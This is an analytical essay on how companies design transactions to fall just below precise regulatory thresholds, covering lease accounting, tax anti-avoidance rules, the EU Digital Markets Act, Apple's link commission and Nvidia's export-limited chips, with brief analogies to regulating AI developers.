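Under the American lease standard of 1976, a company had to record a lease as debt if it ran for at least 75 per cent of the asset's life, if the payments were worth at least 90 per cent of the asset's value, or if the lease passed ownership to the company or let it buy the asset cheaply. Otherwise, the company treated the lease as ordinary rent and recorded no debt.

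Suppose an airline leases a $100 million aircraft that will last 25 years. It signs for 18 years, or 72 per cent of the aircraft's life, to stay below the first line. If it pays about $9.6 million a year, the payments are worth $90 million today at an interest rate of 8 per cent, and it has to record that amount as debt. If it pays just $107,000 a year less, the payments are worth $89 million and it records no debt. With $200 million of other debt and $200 million of shareholders' money, the airline would have a debt-to-equity ratio of 1.45 under the more expensive lease and 1 under the cheaper one.

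In 2005 SEC staff reported to Congress that leases clustered just short of the thresholds. The staff described an industry of lawyers, bankers, accountants and insurers that helped companies design these leases. Hunter, Rose and colleagues, in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, cite earlier evidence from Imhoff and Thomas. After the 1976 standard, companies that had relied heavily on recorded leases sharply reduced them and took on more unrecorded ones.

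The SEC's staff also examined the filings of 200 companies, the 100 largest and 100 chosen at random from the rest. They estimated that American public companies owed about $1.25 trillion under leases they kept off their balance sheets, compared with only about $45 billion under the leases they recorded.

The larger figure is rough, because more than $1 trillion of it comes from scaling up the $10.5 billion owed by the 100 random companies. It also adds up future payments without discounting them. Discounting at 8 per cent would reduce it to between about $840 billion and $1 trillion if the typical lease ran for five to ten years. And it includes every unrecorded lease, even ordinary office tenancies that nobody designed around the rules, so it doesn't show how much debt companies deliberately kept off their balance sheets.

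The staff were fairer to the people who wrote the standard than its critics usually were. The staff thought people would have a much higher opinion of the standard if companies still signed the kinds of leases that existed when it was written. The percentages may have been sensible for the leases of 1976, but companies then changed their leases.

The international standard of the time set no percentages, and its test was whether a lease ran for "the major part" of the asset's life. If the American percentages were the problem, this wording should have brought more debt onto balance sheets. Henderson and O'Brien (2017), in *The standard-setters' toolkit*, looked for this effect among retail and transport companies in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. Their main study period covered the years in which Australia and Britain switched to international standards. Neither leaving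 out the percentages nor explicitly requiring companies to apply the principle made much difference to how often companies recorded leases as debt.

Part of the reason may be that accountants supplied the missing numbers themselves. Kunkel (2020), in *Ambiguities in Accounting and their Impact on Regulatory Arbitrage*, notes that they applied the international standard with the American tests in mind. An accountant deciding what "the major part" means will naturally choose a figure the profession already uses.

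### What the 2016 reforms changed

The lease standards of 2016 removed the percentage tests that SEC staff had advised against in 2003, and also required companies to record a debt for almost every lease longer than a year. According to Deloitte's *FASB’s New Standard Brings Most Leases Onto the Balance Sheet*, both the American and international versions set this debt equal to the present value of the payments the company still owes. The airline would now record $89 million for one lease and $90 million for the other.

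Under the American version, companies still sort leases into two categories, mainly to decide how to spread the cost. If the airline's $89 million lease counts as an operating lease, the cost is $9.5 million every year. If it counts as a finance lease, the airline charges interest and depreciation separately, for a total of about $12.1 million in the first year and $5.6 million in the last. The tests for sorting leases now use phrases such as "the major part", but companies may still apply the old percentages as a reasonable interpretation. So an airline might still prefer 89 per cent to 90, but it has much less to gain. Like the Pakistani tax reform, the new standards work mostly by making it matter less which side of the threshold a lease falls on.

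They also created new lines. A company can keep a lease of 12 months or less off its balance sheet if it is not reasonably certain to buy the asset. In one of Deloitte's examples, a company hires a crane for six months and may extend the hire by up to nine more. It can leave the lease off if it expects to need the crane for nine months in all, but not if it expects to need it for 15. Whether the lease falls within the precise 12-month limit therefore depends on the company's own account of its plans.

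Payments that depend on use are a larger gap, because companies don't count them as debt even when they are virtually certain to pay them. Suppose the airline agrees to pay $5,000 for each hour it flies the aircraft, with no minimum, and flies 1,900 hours a year. It pays the same $9.5 million a year as before but records no debt. This treatment is defensible because an airline that stopped flying would owe nothing, but it also lets a company that is sure to use an asset avoid recording debt.

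Companies can also exploit guarantees about a leased asset's resale value. A company may guarantee that the asset will be worth a certain amount when it goes back to the owner, but in its accounts it counts only the part of the guarantee that it will probably have to pay. Deloitte warns that companies may still be able to make their accounts look better by replacing much of the rent with such guarantees. Kunkel, who interviewed 18 experts about the international reforms, concludes that companies have moved from evading precise rules to "the bending of interpretations".

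### What auditors let through

Lease data show what companies recorded, but not what they tried to do or who stopped them. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley asked 253 audit managers and partners to describe clients' attempts to manage their earnings, which means biasing the accounts towards a result the client's management wants. The auditors recalled 515 attempts and said in each case whether they had made the client adjust the figures.

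Nelson (2002), in *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards*, sorts the attempts by whether they were structured and whether the standard was precise. An attempt is structured if the client changed a real transaction or its timing, as the airline did when it negotiated a lease at 89 per cent. It is unstructured if the client only made a convenient judgement, such as playing down its chance of losing a lawsuit. A standard is precise if it contains a number or specifically allows or forbids the treatment.

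| Standard | Unstructured attempts that auditors corrected | Structured attempts that auditors corrected | All attempts that auditors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 97 of 156 (62%) | 7 of 46 (15%) | 104 of 202 (51%) |
| Imprecise | 115 of 292 (39%) | 7 of 21 (33%) | 122 of 313 (39%) |

Clients structured 23 per cent of their attempts under precise standards and 7 per cent under imprecise ones. When a client had met a precise test, auditors were reluctant to argue that the substance of the deal was different. But auditors corrected a larger share of all attempts under precise standards, because they could point to the rule that an unprepared client had broken. Under imprecise standards they often gave way because they couldn't prove the client wrong.

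Whether precise standards help therefore depends on how many attempts are structured. If auditors kept correcting 62 per cent of unstructured attempts and 15 per cent of structured ones, precise standards would outperform imprecise ones until about half of all attempts were structured. Ordinary companies in the survey were well short of that share, but a group of companies with excellent lawyers and a strong interest in one particular threshold might not fall so far short.

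Auditors in the survey could only describe attempts that they noticed and regarded as attempts, and some well-designed leases probably looked like normal business to them. The survey also doesn't count how many opportunities clients had, so the 313 attempts under imprecise standards don't show that vague wording makes attempts more likely.

Most experiments in Nelson's review found that auditors are in a weaker position with clients when the standard is vague. Trompeter gave audit partners three cases, and they were more willing to accept a client's inflated income where the standard left the answer arguable. Knapp found that audit committee members, the directors who oversee a company's accounts and its auditor, were less likely to back the auditor in a dispute about a matter of judgement than about a definite requirement.

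Clear wording does little, though, if the evidence is open to interpretation. Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson studied professional tax preparers, who must be confident enough in a claim before they put it on a client's return. When given a stricter standard, the preparers interpreted the evidence more generously, and their decisions were just as aggressive as before. Suppose a preparer thinks a claim has a 40 per cent chance of surviving in court, and the required chance rises from one in three to one in two. The preparer can reread the same precedents and decide that the chance is 55 per cent.

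Numbers work better in some standards than in others, partly because a number adds little precision to something people can't measure. Anyone with the contract and an estimate of the asset's life can work out whether a lease exceeds 75 per cent of that life, but nobody can calculate the probability of losing a lawsuit that way. Amer and colleagues found that audit managers disagreed considerably about what "probable" meant, but studies comparing numerical and verbal probabilities reached conflicting results on which produced more agreement.

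### Finance chiefs and the word "major"

Chief financial officers decide what goes into the accounts that auditors review. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments in which these officers had to classify a lease. Those with the less precise standard were less likely to choose the aggressive treatment. They also agreed with one another more, although critics of open wording usually expect less agreement.

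Fear of having to justify the decision seems to be part of the explanation. A finance chief who has stayed below 75 per cent can show a regulator the calculation, but one who has decided that 74 per cent is not "the major part" has to defend that judgment. Agoglia and colleagues found that concerns about being second-guessed by regulators, and about the economic substance of the lease, helped explain the difference.

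Hunter and colleagues summarise two other experiments that also suggest people comply better when the wording is open. Psaros and Trotman asked people whether a company should include another company in its group accounts, and marginally more of them left it out when they had detailed rules. Peytcheva used the drawing that looks like both a duck and a rabbit, and paid participants in a way that favoured "rabbit". The wording of the instructions made no difference when the picture was fairly clear, but when it was ambiguous, fewer people gave the profitable answer if they had principles to apply.

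Hunter and colleagues then ran a modified version of the lease experiment with 135 senior finance staff, 59 from the United States and 76 from Bangladesh, who had an average of 18 years' experience. The participants read about a company that was just short of the profit analysts expected and could reach the forecast by treating a lease as rent. The experiment varied the wording, which was either "75 percent or more" or "the major part" of the asset's life. It also varied the executives' pay. In some versions, executives received shares they could sell at any time, and in others they had to hold their shares for at least five years.

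Participants marked their decision on a scale from 1 (definitely rent) to 10 (definitely debt). With the open wording, the average was 6.9 when executives could sell their shares at once and 5.1 when they had to wait. With the 75 per cent test, the average was slightly higher when they had to wait, but chance could easily explain the difference. So the open wording restrained people more than the 75 per cent test when the pressure was for quick profits, but less when executives cared about the longer term.

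Hunter and colleagues suggest that the staff with long-term incentives cared less about what regulators would think of this year's profit and more about keeping debt off the balance sheet, and that the open wording let them do it. This is plausible, but the experiment only partly supports it. Concern for the lease's economic substance helped explain the decisions only when incentives were short-term. Unlike in the earlier experiments, worry about regulators did not help explain the decisions under either type of incentive.

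The precise condition also required judgement. The lease ran for seven years, with an option to renew for an eighth, and the eighth year counted only if the renewal rent was a bargain. If the asset had a ten-year life, for example, that judgement would decide whether the lease covered 70 or 80 per cent of it. Participants with the 75 per cent test therefore had a clear threshold but could still argue about which side of it the lease fell on, much like the tax preparers.

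None of these lease experiments let participants write the lease themselves, as the airline did. They had to classify a lease that someone else had written. A precise rule is weakest when a company can write its own lease, so the experiments probably understate the harm from precise lines. But they also left out the main weaknesses of open standards, which are that an auditor might give way and a regulator might fail to look.

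The results for finance chiefs and auditors are compatible, because a vague standard makes finance chiefs less sure of getting away with a questionable treatment and makes auditors less able to object to one. The overall effect depends on which of these is larger in practice, and the field evidence is mixed. Henderson and O'Brien found almost no effect for leases. *Principles versus rules based standards* (2024) reports a significant improvement in the quality of accounts after America replaced its industry-by-industry guidance on revenue with a more principles-based standard. That reform changed much more than the precision of the wording, so the improvement may have other causes.

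### Principles in British finance

Britain tried open wording on a larger scale. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then regulated banks, insurers and investment firms, had eleven short principles for businesses, including a duty to treat customers fairly. In 2007 it announced that it would rely more on these principles and less on detailed rules, and would let firms decide how to achieve the outcomes it wanted.

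That September, customers queued outside the branches of Northern Rock to withdraw their savings. The bank had financed long mortgages with short-term borrowing, and lenders had stopped renewing it. The FSA's internal auditors reported in 2008 that the regulator had assigned too few people to the bank, had too little contact with it and had not properly overseen its own supervisors. In March 2009 the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, acknowledged that a purely principles-based regime had limits. He said that principles do not work with people who have no principles, and that firms ought to be frightened of the regulator.

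Northern Rock is weak evidence against open wording itself. Banks also had detailed capital rules, which did little about Northern Rock's dependence on short-term borrowing. But when firms have to work out what a principle requires, someone has to check their answers, and the FSA did not check Northern Rock's carefully enough.

The same principles had more effect when the regulator insisted on them. British banks had sold millions of insurance policies meant to cover loan repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost a job, often to people who could never have claimed. In 2010 the FSA told firms how to deal with complaints about past sales, relying partly on its broad principles. The banks' trade association challenged this in court, arguing that firms that had followed the specific sales rules could not still owe compensation under the principles. It lost in 2011, and firms eventually paid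 customers about £38 billion.

The FSA's successor for consumer matters, the Financial Conduct Authority, returned to open wording in July 2023 with the Consumer Duty. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must also act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. This wording is as open as the old principles, but the regulator published long guidance with it and requires firms to monitor how customers fare. A firm's board must review the results at least once a year. These requirements should make it harder for a firm to claim that it never noticed a problem. But customers can't sue a firm just for breaching the duty, so enforcement depends largely on the regulator's willingness to act.

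### Who checks the answer

Nelson's review recommends open standards only with vigorous enforcement. If a standard draws no clear line, a company can't design a transaction that is certain to comply, so the size of the penalty begins to matter. Hackenbrack and Nelson found that auditors interpreted a vague requirement more conservatively for clients that were more likely to expose them to lawsuits and reputational damage. If the penalty is small, a company can easily use the same vagueness as an excuse.

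The checker's own interests can also bias the judgment. Beeler and Hunton studied audit partners who had to judge whether a client would stay in business. Partners were more likely to read the evidence as reassuring if they had set a low fee to win the client or hoped to sell it other services. A precise standard limits the damage such a partner can do, at least when the client hasn't arranged its affairs to get around the standard. Under an open standard, the partner's opinion may be the only safeguard.

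Strong supervision inside the company is a less certain remedy. In Agoglia and colleagues' experiments, a strong audit committee made finance chiefs less aggressive under the precise standard but had no effect under the open one. The open wording may have already made them cautious, leaving the committee little to correct, or a committee may find it hard to hold anyone to a standard that doesn't specify what they should have done.

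An AI developer that decides whether its own model gives "meaningful" help to an attacker is like a finance chief without an auditor. Open wording gives it freedom to interpret the term, and it need not fear a second opinion unless an outsider can examine the evidence and impose a penalty. Replacing "meaningful" with a pass mark would help only partly, because the developer could do what the tax preparers did and interpret the test results more leniently. Outside evaluators would be a better check, as long as the developer doesn't choose them, pay them and decide whether to rehire them.

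## Can a catch-all clause stop creative compliance?

Lawmakers can combine a numerical threshold with a catch-all clause for conduct that the specific rules miss. Most people then just follow the precise rule, and officials use their judgement only on those who try to get around it. Weisbach favoured such a clause against the mixing bowl tax transaction, but his argument depends on the clause deterring people. Tax authorities have about ninety years' experience of this approach, which judges developed before legislatures adopted it.

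### Form and substance in the courts

In the 1930s the Duke of Westminster could not deduct his gardener's wages from his taxable income, but he could deduct annual payments he had promised by deed. He therefore signed deeds promising his staff fixed sums for seven years, in theory whether or not they kept working for him. He also let them know that he expected them to claim only the rest of their usual wages on top. At a 40 per cent tax rate, replacing £100 of wages this way would save £40. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed the deduction in a judgment reported in 1936. The judges held that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax and that a court must respect the legal form of a genuine deed.

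The American Supreme Court had been less accommodating a year earlier, in *Gregory v. Helvering*. Evelyn Gregory wanted to sell shares that her company owned and keep the proceeds. If the company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead it transferred them to a new company, which passed them to her and dissolved six days after its creation. These steps matched the tax code's definition of a corporate reorganisation, which would have exempted her from the dividend tax. The court ruled that she owed it anyway, because the new company had no business purpose and existed only to pass on the shares.

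British judges moved in this direction in the *Ramsay* case of 1981. A farming company had made a taxable profit and bought a ready-made loss to set against it. As McBarnet describes, the scheme used two loans at 11 per cent interest, then raised one rate to 22 per cent and cut the other to zero. If each loan was for £100,000, the first might then be worth £170,000 and the second £30,000. In simplified terms, the promoters arranged the steps so that the £70,000 gain would be exempt from tax and a matching loss would be deductible. The House of Lords looked at the whole series of steps and found neither a gain nor a loss. It did not overrule the Duke's case, but courts no longer had to consider each document on its own.

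The tax authority used the new *Ramsay* doctrine cautiously. McBarnet reports that inspectors needed permission from head office before relying on it, because the authority did not want taxpayers testing the doctrine's limits in just any case.

### Paying directors in gold

In 2013 the British Parliament added a catch-all clause, the general anti-abuse rule. To use it, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, must show that a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of an arrangement. It must also show that the arrangement was abusive, meaning that it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the relevant tax rules.

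Under the double reasonableness test, a judge who finds a scheme unreasonable must also ask whether anybody could reasonably disagree. If so, the taxpayer wins. The judge considers whether the result fits the policy behind the tax rules, whether the steps were contrived or abnormal, and whether the scheme exploited a shortcoming in the law. It helps the taxpayer if the arrangement follows an established practice that HMRC has accepted.

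HMRC can't issue a final notice cancelling the tax advantage until an independent advisory panel has given its opinion, according to Tax Journal's *GAAR advisory panel publishes new opinions* (2017). Ross Martin's *First opinion of GAAR Advisory Panel* explains that the opinion is not binding, but that any tribunal that hears the case must take it into account.

The GAAR Advisory Panel's first *Opinion Notice* (2017) concerned a company that wanted to reward its two directors with about £150,000 each. The company arranged to buy gold for them, and in return they promised to pay at least its purchase price, adjusted for inflation, to an employee trust at some future date. They sold the gold immediately and paid the company's bill from the gold supplier, so the company owed them about £300,000, which they could withdraw as repayment.

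An ordinary loan from the trust would have been taxable under Parliament's 2011 rules against disguised pay. But those rules reduce the tax charge in some cases when an employee gives something in return for an asset. Two subsections give this relief, and only one of them excludes tax avoidance arrangements. The directors relied on the other, which is why the scheme needed gold. The company also claimed an immediate deduction for the cost.

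The panel could see no reason for the gold except tax. It compared the scheme with the most similar ordinary transaction, in which the company would fund the trust and the trust would lend the money to the directors. Since that loan would have been taxable, the scheme defeated the purpose of the rules. The panel didn't need to decide whether the directors really intended to pay the trust.

HMRC's guidance already included a similar scheme using platinum sponge, and the panel found the example helpful. A rule against paying people in platinum would have missed gold, just as the earlier rule on exchange-traded commodities missed fine wine, but the catch-all clause applied whichever metal was used.

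### When the American clause applies

Congress wrote the American courts' "economic substance doctrine" into the tax code in 2010. A transaction now passes only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its tax effects, and the taxpayer has a substantial non-tax purpose for entering into it. But this test applies only where the doctrine is "relevant", and Congress told courts to decide relevance as if the provision had never been enacted.

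The Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026) shows why that word matters. A 2017 law taxed American companies each year on certain earnings of their foreign subsidiaries, and a related deduction kept those earnings from being taxed again when the companies received them as dividends. The yearly tax fell only on a company that still owned the subsidiary on the last day of its tax year. Liberty Global created $4.8 billion of artificial earnings in a Belgian subsidiary, then sold its interest to its British parent on 28 December 2018. It could treat its $2.4 billion gain on the sale as a dividend and deduct all of it, although nobody had paid the yearly tax on the earnings behind it.

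The Treasury tried to close this gap in 2019 with a regulation backdated to the start of 2018. Liberty at first paid most of the tax, then sued for a refund of almost $110 million. The trial court struck down the regulation because the Treasury had not consulted the public, but it still denied the refund under the catch-all clause, the economic substance doctrine.

Liberty conceded that the first three steps of its plan failed both parts of the test, and the government accepted for the appeal that the plan complied mechanically with the tax code. They disagreed only about whether the doctrine was relevant. In April 2026 the appeal court held, two to one, that it was, because Liberty had used the rules to obtain a benefit Congress did not intend.

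Some filter is necessary because people make many legitimate choices only for tax reasons. Someone who moves savings into a tax-free account, for example, may have no other purpose. The dissenting judge in the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global v. United States* wanted courts to look first at how earlier cases had applied the doctrine. In August 2026 the full court refused to rehear the case over three judges' objections. The dissent from that order argues that the majority's test leaves too much to courts and the government. It cites *Patel*, a 2025 Tax Court decision that also treated relevance as a separate question.

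Relying on earlier cases would make the doctrine more predictable, but a planner could then look for a kind of transaction that no court had considered. The majority's test can cover new schemes, but judges must work out what Congress intended in a situation that Congress probably overlooked. Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine* criticizes the majority for giving no clear framework for this.

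### Motive, decision-makers and penalties

HMRC can use the British anti-abuse rule against a taxpayer, but a taxpayer can't use it to escape a specific rule that produces a harsh result. British company law has tried a clause that works both ways, requiring directors to depart from a specific accounting rule if following it would not give a "true and fair view". McBarnet found that the panel enforcing this requirement had promised to use it against creative compliance but, by 2001, had never done so. Its cases instead involved companies that had relied on the clause to depart from specific rules. A one-way clause is less even-handed, but planners can't use it to justify departing from specific rules.

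A clause with a motive test can spare people who benefit from a gap by accident, like Gergen's couple who divorced after a quarrel. But the test also encourages people to manufacture evidence of a business purpose. The American provision guards against this by also requiring that the taxpayer's economic position really changed. The British rule depends on what an observer could reasonably conclude about the purpose, so the taxpayer's own account doesn't settle the matter.

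Who applies the clause also affects how far people trust it. HMRC has to put its case to a panel of outsiders before it can finally cancel a tax advantage, which slows it down but makes it harder for officials to treat every clever idea as abuse. In the United States, tax examiners can raise the economic substance doctrine without consulting such a panel. Crowell's *Documenting Business Purpose After IRS' 10th Circ. Win* reports that they began raising it more often without clear guidance on when it was relevant.

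A clause that only makes people pay the tax they tried to avoid is a weak deterrent, so in 2016 Parliament added a penalty of up to 60 per cent of that tax. At the maximum penalty, a scheme that saves £100,000 if it works loses £60,000 if it fails, so it is worth trying only if the chance of failure is below 62.5 per cent. If HMRC investigates only half of such schemes, even one that is certain to fail under investigation would succeed half the time, so it would still be worth trying.

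The American penalty is lower, at 20 per cent if the taxpayer disclosed the transaction and 40 per cent otherwise. But Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) points out that liability is strict. A taxpayer can't escape the penalty by showing that a lawyer thought the scheme would work, so a legal opinion loses much of its value as fraud insurance.

### Europe's digital gatekeepers

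The European Union's Digital Markets Act combines numbers and judgement more closely than the tax laws do. It imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses need to reach their customers. The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets these tests:

| Test | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Size | €7.5 billion of annual turnover in the EU for three years, or an average market value of €75 billion in the last year |
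| Reach | The same platform service in at least three member states |
| Users | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| Duration | Both user thresholds met in each of the last three years |

A company above the thresholds can try to rebut the presumption. In February 2024 the European Commission accepted such arguments for Apple's iMessage and for Microsoft's Bing search engine, Edge browser and advertising service. The Commission can also investigate a platform below the thresholds and designate it on broader grounds. The EU's AI Act adapts this power for AI models.

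The Commission used this power on iPadOS, the operating system for Apple's tablets. iPadOS had eleven times the required number of business users but too few end users to meet the threshold. The Commission found that the number of end users was close to the threshold and likely to rise, and that both groups were locked in. It designated iPadOS in April 2024, after an investigation of almost eight months.

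The thresholds therefore mainly determine who bears the burden of proof. A platform with 46 million users must explain why it should be exempt from the duties, while the Commission must make the case for designating one with 44 million. Companies still have a reason to stay below 45 million, because they avoid automatic designation and may gain time, but the Commission could designate them anyway.

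The Act also forbids companies from splitting a service to avoid the thresholds. Otherwise, a company could turn a browser with 60 million users into three with 20 million each. Apple had argued that Safari on its phones, tablets and computers was three different browsers, but the Commission treated them as one. This dispute over definitions shows how much a user threshold depends on what officials count as a single service, although Apple had not split Safari to avoid the law.

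Another part of the Act forbids gatekeepers to undermine their duties by contractual, technical or other means, including the design of their interfaces. This ban applies without proof of intent, and fines for breaches of the Act can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. Such a clause might be useful for app stores, where a company can formally allow something but make it unattractive in practice.

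### Apple's 27 per cent commission

Apple normally takes 30 per cent of what customers pay for digital goods inside iPhone apps. In 2021 an American judge, ruling on a lawsuit by the games company Epic, ordered Apple to stop "prohibiting" developers from including buttons or links to other ways of paying. The order didn't mention commissions, because Apple had never allowed purchases through such links and so had never charged for them.

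According to the appeal court's opinion, reprinted in Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026), Apple considered two plans in response. Under the first, it would have charged no commission but tightly restricted the links, while under the second it would have charged 27 per cent and relaxed most restrictions. Apple combined the second plan's commission with the first plan's restrictions.

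Developers using a link also had to pay somebody to process the payment, which cost more than the 3 per cent they saved. If processing cost 4 per cent, a developer would keep $7 of a $10 purchase made through Apple's own system and $6.90 of one made through a link. Apple also knew that some customers would give up on the way to an outside website. If 20 out of 100 gave up, the developer would keep $552 from the remaining 80, compared with $700 from all 100 through Apple. Links had to be plain text and could appear in only one place, and customers who clicked one saw a warning. By May 2024 there was no evidence that any large developer had been willing to accept these terms.

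In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt and referred the company and one of its officers for criminal investigation. Apple had justified the commission with a consultant's report dated January 2024, but internal documents suggested that it had chosen the rate in July 2023. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the contempt finding. It held that a court may consider the "spirit" of an order when someone uses a doubtful literal reading to evade it, because otherwise the winner of a lawsuit would have to return to court to close each new loophole.

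The judge had also banned Apple from charging any commission on these purchases. The appeal court sent the ban back to the judge, calling it "more like a punitive criminal contempt sanction" (quoted in Perkins Coie's *Epic v. Apple*). Apple may eventually be able to charge a commission, but not one so high that it makes links pointless.

In June 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to decide in this case whether a court can punish a breach of an order's spirit when the order does not mention the conduct (*Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026). Argument is due on 11 January 2027, and 32 US states want the court to uphold the contempt finding, according to IANS's *32 US states back Epic in Supreme Court fight* (2026). Apple argues that it allowed the links, as the order required, and that there was at least reasonable doubt about the rest. AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's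 arguments* (2026) reports that the federal government also objected to the "spirit" standard, although it did not take sides in the case.

Even if Apple won, its scheme might not have complied. The Ninth Circuit found that two of the link restrictions broke the order's strict wording. The commission might also break the order on an ordinary reading, because a price so high that nobody will pay it works much like a prohibition. But the Supreme Court could make judges spell out in advance what their orders forbid, which would give companies more room to comply creatively.

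### Do catch-all clauses deter people?

The British anti-abuse panel had published only four opinions by December 2017. That could be because the rule had deterred people from abusive schemes, or because HMRC rarely used it. At least two of the other opinions concerned very similar gold schemes, and Tax Journal's *GAAR panel's first ruling* (2017) called it surprising that advisers were still selling them in 2015. So the rule did not deter everyone in its first two years. But the 60 per cent penalty didn't exist then, and the panel hadn't given any opinions, so clients had less to fear than they would now.

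American merger law is a more discouraging example. Its regulations have long required officials to ignore any device that companies use to avoid notification and to look at the substance of the deal, but Kepler and colleagues found an excess of deals just below the thresholds. The excess might have been larger without the clause, and a company that really accepts a lower price may not be using a "device". Still, a broad clause does not remove bunching when officials can't easily tell a real price cut from a device to avoid notification.

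McBarnet's accounting research suggests that a catch-all can make creative compliance less attractive without ending it. After Parliament broadened the definition of a subsidiary in 1989, companies turned to joint ventures in which two partners each held half. The partners could claim that neither "actually exercised" control, so the venture's debts appeared in neither partner's accounts. A company had kept control of its old orphan subsidiary, but in a genuinely deadlocked venture its partner had a veto, so hiding debt now meant giving up some control.

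Regulators may also hesitate to use broad powers. One of the accounting regulators whom McBarnet and Whelan interviewed feared that "a daft judge can kill a standard". The panel enforcing the accounting rules could ask a court to make directors personally pay for correcting misleading accounts, but by 2001 it had taken no cases to court. McBarnet sees some sense in holding back, because companies may fear an untested power more than one whose limits they know. But that fear will fade if the regulator never acts.

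Apple's conduct after the contempt order is better evidence that enforcement can work. Within days, Apple changed its American rules, and Spotify and Amazon added links to their apps. Apple had known the purpose of the original order for more than three years, but it allowed workable links only after a judge examined its internal documents and punished it.

### Fair notice

Critics say that catch-all clauses are too uncertain, punish people retrospectively and give officials too much power. Montana's highest court had similar worries about the state's speed law. But that law gave Stanko no numerical limit to follow, whereas taxpayers have thousands of pages of specific rules and usually need to think about the catch-all only if they do something contrived. Liberty Global had little reason to be surprised. It went through sixteen versions of its plan while closely following the Treasury's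 efforts to close the gap, and its executives knew that a new regulation might apply retroactively.

Precise rules don't guarantee certainty either, since they can become too intricate to follow. Picciotto (2005), in *Constructing Compliance*, cites John Braithwaite's suggestion that general principles and specific rules may work better together.

But Picciotto also gives a reason to be wary of officials who are sure they know the spirit of a law, which is that people often sincerely disagree about what even a basic rule means. When Picciotto informally asked colleagues which expenses employees could deduct from their taxable income, the answers differed significantly, even among tax researchers. An official could easily mistake this kind of disagreement for abuse. The double reasonableness test guards against this by protecting any view that a reasonable person could hold, but it also protects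 some schemes that most people would consider abusive.

Governments can reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples or answering questions in advance. The Ralph Report called for Australia to clarify its anti-avoidance rule without "mapping the minefield" for planners. McBarnet replies that this only restates the problem, because planners learn a little more from every answer about which schemes the rule catches. The platinum example did not have this effect in the gold case, because the panel used it as an illustration of abuse rather than a complete definition.

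The need for clear notice also depends on what happens to the person who guesses wrong. Making the directors pay the tax they would have owed on an ordinary loan is much less severe than fining them or holding them in contempt. A regulator using a catch-all against an AI developer could similarly start by requiring the tests and safeguards that would have applied above the threshold, and save heavy penalties for a developer that ignored this decision or hid its plans. Because there are so few leading developers, the regulator could tell each one what it had to do, as the Commission did with Apple.

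## Did chip makers design products to fall just below export limits?

The American government has used both precise thresholds and a catch-all power to keep the best AI chips out of China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security publishes the thresholds. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has the most at stake. There are too few products to measure whether they bunch just below the limits, but comparing the products with the rules shows fairly clearly why Nvidia chose particular specifications.

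### The limits of 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) began requiring a licence to export certain chips to China, and said it would normally refuse applications. It feared that China would use the chips to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens.

A chip needed a licence only if it reached both a processing limit and a transfer limit. The processing limit was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip could perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip could reach that score with 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. The transfer limit was 600 gigabytes of data a second exchanged with other chips.

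A chip that fell below either limit did not need a licence, so Nvidia could keep a chip's processing power, however great, and slow down its connections. It offered Chinese customers the A800 and later the H800. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that Nvidia designed its chips for China around the transfer limit and that this was legal.

The bureau had anticipated some tricks. The transfer limit covered chips that were "programmable to have" the faster rate, so a company couldn't avoid the limit by slowing a chip with software and letting the customer speed it up again. The rules also counted several chips on one circuit board as a single chip. But a company could comply by permanently cutting one specification, and the bureau took the figures from the maker's own manual or brochure.

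The effect of the cut depended on what the customer was doing. Developers train large models on many chips, which have to stop now and then to exchange results. Suppose each round of training takes 90 milliseconds of calculation and 10 of exchange. Cutting the transfer rate from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second lengthens the exchange to 15 milliseconds, so the round takes 105 milliseconds instead of 100. The customer can make up for that by buying about 5 per cent more chips. If the exchange had taken half of each round, training would take 25 per cent longer. A model small enough to run on one chip would not slow down.

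### Processing power and density

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledged that some chips outside the limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The bureau dropped the transfer limit and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a processing score, renamed total processing performance, of 4,800 or more.

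Buyers could still get round the limit by buying more of a weaker chip. Three chips that score 1,700 each have the same total as one that scores 5,100. The bureau therefore added a measure called performance density, the processing score divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. A data-centre chip that scored at least 1,600 also needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. CSET suggests that officials wanted to lower the processing limit to 1,600, but this would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and gaming chips. Density helps separate these from newer, more efficient designs.

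For chips slightly below these limits, exporters had to notify the bureau before shipping to China, and officials had 25 days to review the sale. This applied to data-centre chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Here is how both sets of rules would treat four invented data-centre chips:

| Chip | Processing score | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
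|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 600 | 800 | 6.3 | Licence | Licence |
| B | 5,000 | 400 | 800 | 6.3 | No licence | Licence |
| C | 2,300 | 900 | 500 | 4.6 | No licence | Notification |
| D | 2,300 | 900 | 800 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |

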